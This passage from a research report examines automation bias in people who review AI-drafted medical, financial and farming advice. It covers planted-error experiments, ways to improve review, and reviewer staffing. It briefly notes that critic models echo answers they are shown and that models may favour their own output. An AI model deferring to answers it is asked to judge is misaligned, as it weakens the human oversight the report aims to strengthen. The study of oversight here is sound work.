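| 5% | 30 | 47.5 | 39% |
| 1% | 6 | 49.5 | 11% |

With a poor AI, the reviewer follows up four hunches and finds three mistakes, whereas with a good one they follow up nine and find only one. After a few weeks with the good AI, most people will understandably stop following up some of their hunches. They also get less practice at recognising errors, because they see so few.

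When a person doesn't understand a case, their letter about it often rambles or contradicts itself, and reviewers are used to having that clue. Fluent AI writing removes it, because a language model can write a smooth paragraph about a disease the patient doesn't have. "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one," says Sarah Preum, a computer scientist quoted in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). Preum's team compared AI-drafted replies with real ones and analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors.

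The evidence that fluency itself misleads reviewers is thin. Sánchez calls the idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The closest may be an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which people viewed pictures of skin conditions with different kinds of AI help, including explanations written by a language model. DHInsights, a health technology publication, reports that participants without clinical training were easily swayed when the AI sounded confident. Many study reviewers are closer in expertise to those participants than to a dermatologist.

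Agreeing is also less work than checking. An officer can approve a pesticide dose by pressing a button, but rejecting it means finding the label, redoing the sum and writing a new message. The eye surgeons who edited AI answers about cataracts spent more than twice as long on drafts they changed as on those they left alone. Dartmouth reports that correcting AI replies can take physicians longer than writing their own.

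The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they already had a favourable view of AI. People also defer more to advice that is harder to verify, according to Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A heavy workload should make this worse, although *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that experiments on time pressure have given mixed results.

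Finally, reviewers can feel that they share responsibility with the machine. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, cite earlier work on a "moral buffer", meaning that people feel less accountable for what they do through an automated system. A study reviewer also has reasons to think that somebody else has already caught the serious mistakes, since the developers tested the tool, the ethics board approved the trial and the consent form warned the participant. This is the least tested of the mechanisms, and Green and Chen did not measure it. However, Sánchez points out that a doctor could face legal trouble for following wrong AI advice or for rejecting right advice, which might make some doctors more careful and others more eager to follow the AI.

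### Experiments with planted errors

The cleanest way to measure automation bias is to count how often people have the right answer, see a wrong suggestion and change their minds. *Stuck on Suggestions* traces this measure to a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. Most experiments use a simpler method, comparing how people perform with right suggestions and with wrong ones. This comparison counts the loss of good advice as part of the harm done by bad advice.

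An influential example predates the use of language models in clinics. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and put each into a standard category of cancer risk. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the category, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

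| Radiologists' experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong, although they could see the mammogram throughout. The experiment shows that wrong advice can sway experts even when they can examine the evidence themselves. It is a poor guide to how often this happens at work, where the AI makes fewer errors and the reading affects a patient.

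Clinicians did better with older automation, the software that interprets heart tracings. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of cases where the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary drugs. Their detection rate of about three-quarters was roughly double that of the physicians in Biro's experiment. One likely reason is that anyone who can read a heart tracing can quickly check the software's interpretation.

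#### Language models and trained physicians

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors who know about AI's faults can avoid being misled by them. The trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources.

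The researchers randomly gave half the physicians the model's unaltered recommendations. The other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors who didn't know which group each physician was in then scored the physicians' reasoning.

| | Recommendations without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
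| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% interval 10.0 to 26.6) |

Those averages understate the drop in the faulty cases. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, the physicians' reasoning scores fell by about 28 points in each. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The physicians had chosen to consult the model, had been trained to doubt it, and had more than 12 minutes per case. Few study reviewers will have all three advantages. The age of the model, ChatGPT-4o, matters little because the researchers wrote the errors in. But the trial doesn't show that the course was useless, because all the physicians had taken it and might have done even worse without it. No group worked without AI, so some of the gap between the groups may come from good advice that the second group never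 got.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents at Ankara University read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. In half of the responses, the estimate was deliberately wrong. Among residents in their first three years, the share who chose the right next step fell from 77.3% with a correct estimate to 45.3% with a wrong one. For cancers, a falsely low estimate reduced the share from 92% to 48%. Among residents in their fourth and fifth years, the share who chose correctly hardly changed, from 90.7% with a correct estimate to 89.3% with a wrong one.

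Surprisingly, residents with four or five years' experience resisted wrong advice when the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did not. The way the cases were presented may explain the difference. The residents read written descriptions with the important findings already picked out, and the false estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, so someone who knew what the descriptions meant could see that the number was absurd. A mammogram is harder to judge with certainty, and suggestions influence people most when they are unsure.

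The juniors had some doubt about the wrong estimates, but not enough to act on it. Their median confidence in these estimates was 3 on a five-point scale, compared with 4 for the correct ones. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found the same pattern. Participants trusted the incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. Reviewers may therefore approve a recommendation even when they have doubts about it.

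#### When the citation seems to agree

Showing sources beside a draft usually helps reviewers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, an assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers and sources, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

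This design comes close to the clean measure of automation bias, because it records what the physician thought first. There were 48 occasions on which the physician was right and CORA was wrong:

| Did the physician think a source supported CORA's wrong answer? | Occasions | Physician kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| Yes | 23 | 8 (35%) |

The physicians had good reason to be impressed by a citation. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a source supported its answer and 65.8% of the time when none did, as judged by the majority of physicians who rated each question. Looking for a supporting source is a good habit, but it fails in the worst cases, where a real passage seems to support a wrong answer.

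The numbers in the table are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random. Questions with a misleading source may simply be harder, and physicians who had already been persuaded might have judged the source more generously. Still, the gap is very large. For a study reviewer, an equivalent misleading source would be a true sentence from a pesticide label for a different crop, or from a bank's terms for a loan the participant doesn't have.

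### Loans, bail and public services

There is much less evidence on decisions about money. Green and Chen ran the most useful experiment, on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They asked 732 people to estimate how likely loan applicants were to default, and another 1,156 to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to be arrested again or miss their court date if released before trial. Each person judged 40 real cases whose outcome was known and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Some worked alone, while the rest also saw an algorithm's prediction in one of five formats.

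The researchers scored each prediction from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. People judging loans alone averaged 0.757, people who simply saw the algorithm's figure averaged 0.802, and the algorithm scored 0.823. The advice helped, but people overrode it in the wrong cases often enough that they would have done better to copy it.

A good reviewer should follow the algorithm only when it is right. Green and Chen tested for this in all five formats for both loan and bail decisions, ten tests in total. People relied more on better predictions in only one test, in which they judged loans and also saw an explanation. They relied less on better predictions in three of the bail tests, and the other six tests showed no clear relationship. People also couldn't judge the algorithm's accuracy, and greater confidence didn't go with better predictions in any format. A supervisor therefore shouldn't treat a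 reviewer's confidence as evidence that the review is working.

People given a form with the algorithm's prediction already filled in did no worse than people who saw the same prediction beside an empty form. This result counts against the idea that reviewers approve wrong advice because the answer is already filled in for them, but it may not hold for a written draft, which takes far more work to replace than a number.

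People in the bail cases also relied on the algorithm unevenly. When it predicted a higher risk than they would have guessed alone, they moved about halfway towards its figure if the defendant was black, but only an eighth of the way if the defendant was white. A reviewer might likewise question a harsh recommendation for one kind of participant and approve it for another. An overall detection rate would hide this, so a team should break the rate down by group where it has enough cases.

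These were laypeople, most of them only slightly or moderately familiar with lending or the courts, and they were predicting outcomes rather than approving advice. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 people. Participants across the three included officials. They got the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

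In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the group that the person concerned belonged to, whether the advice came from a machine or a human. The researchers call this selective adherence. They found no such pattern in the third experiment, which tested civil servants. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers think the scandal had made officials more alert to the problem. If they are right, reviewers can learn to watch for a particular kind of error after seeing the harm it does.

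### Evidence that people can catch the machine's mistakes

The most encouraging study took place in a working public service, the telephone hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners there decide which reports to investigate, with the help of an algorithm that scores the risk to the child from the family's records. For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the inputs to the scores, so screeners unknowingly saw wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment.

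The screeners were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarises the study, emphasises that screeners could look up the correct records in the county's data systems.

This is better evidence than a simulation in one respect, because the decisions affected real children. The screeners were less likely to follow wrong scores than right ones, but that comparison doesn't show what share of the errors they caught. A risk score is also easier to doubt than a paragraph of advice, because it comes without an argument. And a screener who has just heard about an injured child already has a reason to ignore a low number.

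Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that many laboratory experiments exaggerate automation bias. They compared studies in which people analysed data with an AI's help and found nine with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the studies with bias used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. Another two gave experts a task unlike their normal work. Some bias appeared in three studies where experts did a realistic task, but it was much weaker. All four studies without evidence of bias also used experts on realistic tasks.

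The pattern is plausible, although the survey lists one of its nine studies twice, so its three groups add up to ten. A dozen or so studies that differ in many ways also can't show that motivation was the reason. Biro's 20 physicians were experts doing something very close to their daily work, and their results show that expertise and realism don't remove automation bias, though they may reduce it.

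Some health professionals are in little danger of accepting too much AI advice. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer records of 75 staff at a large health system in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI's draft replies. Improving the instructions to the AI raised use from 12% to 20%. The pilot study of nurses discusses a study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgement and followed correct AI advice more than incorrect advice.

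However, a doctor who ignores four drafts out of five may still send the fifth without reading it properly, so low use doesn't mean good checking. In a study where drafts are reviewed before release, reviewers also can't leave a draft unused, because a participant is waiting for an answer.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a clinical trial that looked for signs that specialists were copying a chatbot's reports and found none. Some specialists saw patients whom the chatbot, PreA, had already helped to prepare for the visit, while others worked without it. A classifier trained to tell the two sets of clinical notes apart did little better than chance, and the diagnoses, tests and treatments recorded did not differ significantly. These results are reassuring about wholesale copying in a real clinic. But the researchers planted no errors in the chatbot's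 reports, and the doctors talked to and examined the patients themselves, which most study reviewers will never do.

### What carries over to study reviewers

The studies disagree partly because people had different information to check the AI's advice against. The screeners in Allegheny County could look at the family's records themselves. The specialists who worked with PreA had the patient in the room, and the senior residents in Ankara had a plain description that contradicted the AI. People in these three groups mostly resisted bad advice, or at least noticed it. Biro's physicians had a short message from a patient and a confident reply to it. A study reviewer who sees only the participant's question and the AI's draft is in a similar position.

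An independent source of facts isn't always enough, since Dratsch's radiologists had the mammogram and still followed the AI's suggestion. It seems to help most when the reviewer can quickly and clearly see that the draft conflicts with the facts. An extension officer can easily check a dose against a label, but it is harder to check a diagnosis against a photograph of a diseased leaf, or to tell whether a trader can afford a loan.

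Reviewers' experience matters too, and many research teams can only afford to hire recent graduates, field staff or nurses working outside their specialty. The juniors in Ankara and the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment suffered most from wrong advice, and Liu and colleagues report that non-specialists and junior trainees are more likely to agree with an AI's mistakes. A team can't assume that its reviewers will perform like the senior doctors in a published study.

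The error rates in these experiments are far higher than most study reviewers will see. The AI was wrong in 22% of Biro's drafts, 30% of Dratsch's test cases and half of the cases that Qazi's misled group and the Ankara residents saw. With a more accurate AI, reviewers will have less reason to stay alert and less practice at catching errors, so they may well miss a larger share of those that remain. The frequent errors in the experiments might also have made some people suspicious of all the AI's advice, including the good advice. None of these experiments followed the same reviewers through months of checking nearly perfect drafts, as reviewers in a successful study would have to do.

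Reviewers probably check advice more carefully when the consequences are real. Someone who must call a farmer about a ruined crop has more reason to read closely than a volunteer with a fictional patient. The studies of heart tracings and the Allegheny hotline, which involved real patients and children, gave more encouraging results than most of the simulations. But the reviewers in those two studies also had better information than Biro's physicians, so the studies can't show how much of the difference came from the stakes.

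For money and farming, almost all conclusions have to be extrapolated from medicine. Green and Chen tested laypeople on numerical predictions, and none of the experiments here tested whether debt counsellors or extension officers would catch wrong advice planted among drafts. There is no obvious reason why they should be immune. A debt counsellor reading a friendly, well-organised answer about interest rates is just as inclined to agree with it as a doctor reading one about stomach viruses.

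Until a team has measured its own reviewers, it should plan for them to catch closer to a third of the AI's errors than the 60% used in the earlier examples. This is a cautious guess from one small experiment. If an AI gets 5% of 600 recommendations wrong, reviewers who catch a third of the errors will miss 20. If they also spoil 1% of the correct recommendations, they will add about six errors, so about 26 will reach participants instead of 30. At these rates, review before release would do harm on balance whenever the AI's error rate was below about 3%, unless the errors reviewers caught were much worse than the ones they introduced.

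## Reducing automation bias

If reviewers catch only a third of the AI's errors, most of its wrong recommendations still reach participants. The cheapest remedies change what reviewers see and when they see it, so a team can try them before hiring anyone.

### Judging the case before seeing the draft

The simplest change is to hide the AI's draft until the reviewer has read the participant's question and noted their own answer in a few words. Reviewers can't anchor on an answer they haven't seen, and if the two answers disagree, they have a reason to check more carefully. Liu and colleagues describe a supervision model for trainee doctors, DEFT-AI, that works this way.

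*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared using AI from the start with answering alone first. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven could use the AI from the start. The other 43 answered alone, pasted their answers into the chat and then decided whether to revise them. The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the other group 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both scores were higher than the 75% that the second group had averaged before consulting the AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the other group, a statistically significant difference.

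The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it. When an adviser is that good, people who rely on it less will tend to do worse. The trial therefore measures how much judging first lowers performance when the AI is mostly right, but not how much harm it prevents when the AI is wrong. Judging first added little time. Physicians who did so took 688 seconds per case instead of 631, or 723 seconds excluding six people who didn't follow the instructions.

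Doctors may also stick with their first answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which suggestions made before a doctor had formed a hypothesis improved accuracy, but later ones barely helped.

In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) report a more favourable result. They gave 130 British online workers two puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. People who could try each puzzle alone before consulting ChatGPT got 67% right, compared with 49% for people who had ChatGPT from the start and 33% for people without it. But ChatGPT's answers were always correct, and the first group opened about twice as many of them as the second, so they may have done better simply because they read more good advice. If so, the benefit may not carry over to reviewers,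 who have to read the AI's draft anyway.

### Making the reviewer stop and check

Judging first is an example of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people as they decide so that they can't just go with their first impression. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist might require a doctor to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice.

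In one study, 199 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI made a suggestion for each meal, and was wrong about the main source of carbohydrates a quarter of the time. Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows the results for meals where the AI was wrong.

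| | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| One of the three forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | n/a | 49% |

The three forcing designs undid a little under half of the damage. They didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether judging before seeing the AI's recommendation works better than a 30-second wait.

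Across all the meals, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right (very roughly 67% instead of 72%, working back from the averages). Forcing is still worth using for a pesticide dose, where the AI's mistakes could do far more harm than the reviewer's, but perhaps not for a savings target.

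People also found the forcing designs more complex, and tended to prefer the designs with which they caught fewer wrong suggestions. If a team lets reviewers vote on which design to use, they may choose the least safe one.

Another option is to require reviewers to give a reason before they can approve a recommendation. A hurried reviewer can enter "looks fine" every time, so the wording of the question probably matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 online workers check AI-written plans, and drafts based on them, for tasks such as summarising product reviews. Three of the five plans contained a planted error. One group answered questions about what the plan assumed, another considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

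People who were asked about assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who were asked what-if questions, but neither group differed clearly from people who got no questions. In the paper's adjusted analysis, the assumptions group had lower odds of accurate feedback than the group without questions, which contradicts the paper's main result. Doing both exercises didn't help either, although people rated the combination the most helpful.

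General prompts to think harder therefore seem weak. Asking reviewers to name one fact that the AI may have missed is more promising. None of these experiments tested that directly, but people seem to resist bad advice best when they can see a fact that plainly contradicts it.

### A fertiliser loan on two screens

In an invented example, a maize farmer asks in March whether to borrow 10,000 shillings for fertiliser. She sells milk, which leaves her about 2,500 shillings a month after household costs, and she will harvest in September. The AI drafts this reply:

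> Yes, this loan looks affordable. You would repay 2,200 shillings a month from April to August, or 11,000 in total. You have about 2,500 a month to spare, so you can make the payments before your harvest comes in.

On an approve-or-edit screen, the reviewer sees the question and this draft. They check that five payments of 2,200 make 11,000 and that 2,200 is less than 2,500. They might add a line about buying the fertiliser early before approving it.

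The second screen hides the draft until the reviewer enters how much the farmer already owes and when she must repay it. The reviewer opens the farmer's enrolment form and finds that she owes 7,500 shillings on a school-fees loan, with 1,500 due on the fifth of each month from April to August. The reviewer enters both facts, and the draft appears.

The error is now obvious. The farmer would owe 3,700 shillings a month but have only 2,500, so she would fall short in April, five months before the harvest. The reviewer could tell her to ask for a loan she can repay after the harvest, or to borrow only about 4,500 shillings, which would cost about 1,000 a month on the same terms.

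Every sum in the draft was correct, but the draft left something out. The information that exposed the omission was on file all along, though nothing on the first screen gave the reviewer a reason to look for it.

The second screen won't reveal that the fertiliser is wrong for the farmer's soil, or that she also owes her brother money and didn't mention it. It needs an "unknown" option that blocks approval until somebody has asked her, because otherwise a busy reviewer will enter zero. The check might add a minute if the debt is on file, or ten if someone has to phone her. The team has to allow for that time when it decides how many reviewers to hire.

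### Marking doubtful statements

Software can highlight the parts of a draft that are uncertain or that no source supports, so that reviewers look there first. They can read a coloured mark in a second or two. Choosing what to mark is difficult because, as Liu and colleagues point out, language models tend to express high confidence whether or not their answers are right. In the meal experiment, people who saw a line stating the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was low did no better than people who saw only the explanation.

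Asking several models may work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests and a traffic light beside each recommendation. Their reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than that of the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

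According to the trial's registry entry of the same title on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and their average determines the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT were usually right 90% of the time, an average of 85% would give a red light and 95% an orange one.

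This is the most useful trial for a study team, because trained professionals faced planted errors and the cue took almost no effort to use. The gain was about half the 14 points that physicians lost to faulty advice in the group's earlier trial, although the physicians and the model were different. But the score combines cases with right and wrong advice, and the researchers tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either one may account for most of the gain. GPT-5.1, the model being checked, was also one of the three raters. A model may spot errors that a researcher inserted more easily than errors it would make itself.

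Marks can also make everything unmarked look safe. The fertiliser draft leaves out the debt, so there is no sentence about it to mark red, and the draft could easily be marked green because its figures are right. A team could reduce the risk by marking only doubtful passages and never labelling the rest as checked.

A study could also withhold drafts that the AI is unsure about. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher who studies AI in medicine. His team's study of 227 radiologists found that uncertain AI advice made their performance worse. Rajpurkar proposed leaving uncertain cases to doctors and showing them AI advice only when they are unsure. Reviewers in a study would then have to write some answers from scratch, which took the eye surgeons nearly twice as long as editing a draft.

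### Explanations and the radiology experiment

According to Liu and colleagues, having the AI explain its recommendations doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes raises trust in wrong recommendations. People often propose explanations so that a reviewer can find the step where the AI went wrong, but an explanation also gives the reviewer more reasons to agree. In the meal experiment, people who saw a wrong suggestion with an explanation did far worse than people who had no AI.

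The kind of explanation may matter. Spitzer and colleagues recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience, and asked them to diagnose the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. They typed in their own diagnosis instead of picking from a list. The researchers randomly assigned 24 of them to work without AI, and the others to see one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

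- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, in order, each with a short justification
- one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

The researchers left GPT-4's own errors in place.

| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| Cases GPT-4 got right | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 (top of the list) | 16 of 20 |
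| Change in accuracy compared with no AI, in percentage points | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two rows cover cases where the explanation itself was right or wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians catch the AI's errors, but their figures support a weaker claim. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning agreed with it about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. They did better mainly because they accepted correct advice more often, and GPT-4 was also right about one more patient in the version they saw.

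The researchers checked this by looking only at patients for whom all three versions were right or all three were wrong. For these patients, the step-by-step group got 94.0% right, the list group 95.8% and the single-diagnosis group 89.6%, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in a separate analysis that allowed for GPT-4's errors, so the question remains open.

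The result for the list is more worrying, because radiologists gave its top diagnosis in at least 63% of the cases where that diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make people feel the list is complete, so they stop thinking about what isn't on it. But the figures for wrong advice come from only four to seven patients per group, and these patients differed between groups, so the list may have been wrong about patients whom radiologists would have misdiagnosed anyway.

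In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and in the others it ran unseen. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time if they could see its suggestions and 39% of the time if they couldn't. Much of what looks like obedience to the AI may therefore be coincidence, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Displaying the suggestions raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one from 62% to 75%, but consultations took 10.7% longer. The company that makes the system was involved in the research.

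Long explanations take study reviewers more time to read and may not help them. The step-by-step outputs were about 125 words longer than the single diagnoses, which adds roughly half a minute of reading per draft, or nearly an hour per 100 drafts. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. It also can't show what the model left out. The draft about the fertiliser loan already included the AI's reasoning, which made the bad advice more convincing.

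A short calculation that the reviewer can redo is better than a paragraph of argument. If the team wants explanations, it should show them only after the reviewer has given their own view, and it should avoid ranked lists of options.

### A second AI as critic

A second model could check the draft for faults and list them for the reviewer. This requires little computing, and a short critique takes perhaps 20 seconds to read. The critique can also point out what the draft omits, such as whether the farmer has other debts.

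In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI criticised both its own diagnosis and the physician's, and listed where they agreed and disagreed. An earlier study used the same cases with ordinary GPT-4 and found no significant benefit, so the structured comparison may have helped. But far more of the physicians in the earlier study had never used generative AI, and neither study isolated the effect of the critique. In 10% of the cases where the physician answered first, the AI did not show the comparison.

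The critic may also simply agree with the answer it is shown. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, then compared 58 conversations. When the AI had seen the physician's answer, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it hadn't, its list matched another physician's three diagnoses in only 3%. Telling the AI to be independent wasn't enough. The critic should first answer the participant's question without seeing the draft or the reviewer's opinion, and then compare the answers.

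Two models can also make the same mistake. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that an AI judge's ratings of answers to surgical patients' questions closely matched physicians' ratings, but it warns of shared errors and of models favouring their own output. A critic model from a different developer is probably safer, though it may have been trained on much of the same text. A draft can still be unsafe when the critic finds no problems, so the reviewer should make a first judgement before reading the critique.

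### Training, warnings and pay

Training people in AI's faults may do some good, but it isn't enough alone. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* shows that physicians still followed faulty advice after a 20-hour course on those faults. The lights in the traffic-light trial helped even though everyone in it had already had at least ten hours of AI training.

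Training in the subject looks more useful. Among the 20 radiology residents whom Dusunceli Atman and colleagues tested, the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high for seniors as for juniors, though the sample is tiny. Researchers can teach their reviewers the 30 or so facts that matter most in the study's drafts, such as dose limits and typical interest rates, even though they can't give them three more years of residency. Liu and colleagues suggest that medical students practise on AI answers containing plausible but impossible options, and reviewers could likewise practise on faulty drafts from the pilot.

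Labelling a draft as AI-written probably does little to reduce automation bias. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists thought less of advice labelled as coming from an AI, but relied on it just as much and were no more accurate.

Some evidence supports paying reviewers for accuracy. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI advice declined to answer 35% of the time, compared with 1% for those who had it. Paying people with AI advice for correct answers raised their rate to 7%. Across several experiments, such payments made people more likely to override the AI, and more accurate when they had its advice. A reviewer who never says "I don't know" won't escalate anything, so a team could pay a small bonus for correct decisions on test cases, including correct decisions to escalate. It shouldn't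 pay for each change, because reviewers will then start making changes that worsen good drafts.

### Rotation and breaks

Long runs of correct drafts make people less watchful, so breaking up those runs seems sensible. A reviewer might alternate hourly between checking drafts and phoning participants. None of the experiments here tested this on people who review AI advice, and the best session length is a guess. Rest breaks would also reduce the time available for reviewing, by a sixth if reviewers rested for ten minutes in every hour.

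Time pressure may worsen automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and again two weeks later with an AI's help. They replaced a correct estimate with the AI's wrong one at a rate of about 7%. A time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because people relied more on the AI. A team that can't provide breaks should at least remove any countdown clock from the screen.

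### Ranking the remedies

This ranking reflects the strength of the evidence that each remedy helps people resist wrong advice, not how much a study might gain from using the remedy.

| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traffic light with an accuracy figure | Reasoning scores 7.6 points higher, with errors in half the cases | Physicians |
| 2 | Judging first, waiting, or asking to see the AI's answer | People followed wrong advice 48% of the time instead of 64% | Online workers |
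| 3 | Step-by-step explanation | Better accuracy overall, but no clear drop in agreement with wrong advice | Radiologists |
| 4 | Critique by an AI | Better scores than without AI, but no test of the critique alone | Physicians |
| 5 | Questions about the draft's assumptions | No clear advantage over asking nothing | Online workers |
| 6 | Training about AI | Trained physicians still followed wrong advice; no untrained group | Physicians |
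| 7 | Rotation and breaks | None | Nobody |

Only online workers took part in the experiments cited here on the 30-second wait, the button that reveals the AI's answer, the AI's own confidence percentage and the questions about assumptions. Physicians have tried making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice, but the evidence that this protects against wrong advice also comes from online workers. No remedy was tested on students alone, but the experiments didn't include any debt counsellors or extension officers.

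No study has directly tested asking reviewers to name a fact before they see the draft, so the table leaves this method out. It is still a good first choice for advice about loans and doses, because it can expose an omission and usually takes about a minute. A team could add the traffic light next, and should be more hesitant to adopt long explanations.

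## Matching the number of reviewers to the volume of advice

Asking reviewers to look up a fact before they see the AI's draft adds about a minute to each review, or about ten hours of work a day for 600 drafts. If a study doesn't pay for those hours, its reviewers will fall behind and start skimming.

### How many reviewers a study needs

Suppose an AI writes 600 recommendations a day and each takes three minutes on average to review. That is 30 hours of work a day. Someone on an eight-hour shift has perhaps six hours for reviewing, after breaks and meetings, so five people could just about do the work if none of them ever fell ill or had to wait for a draft.

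A team should plan for more people than that. Utilisation is the share of reviewers' available time that arriving work takes up, and for these five people it is 100%. With a limit of 80%, each reviewer can take on 4.8 hours of work a day:

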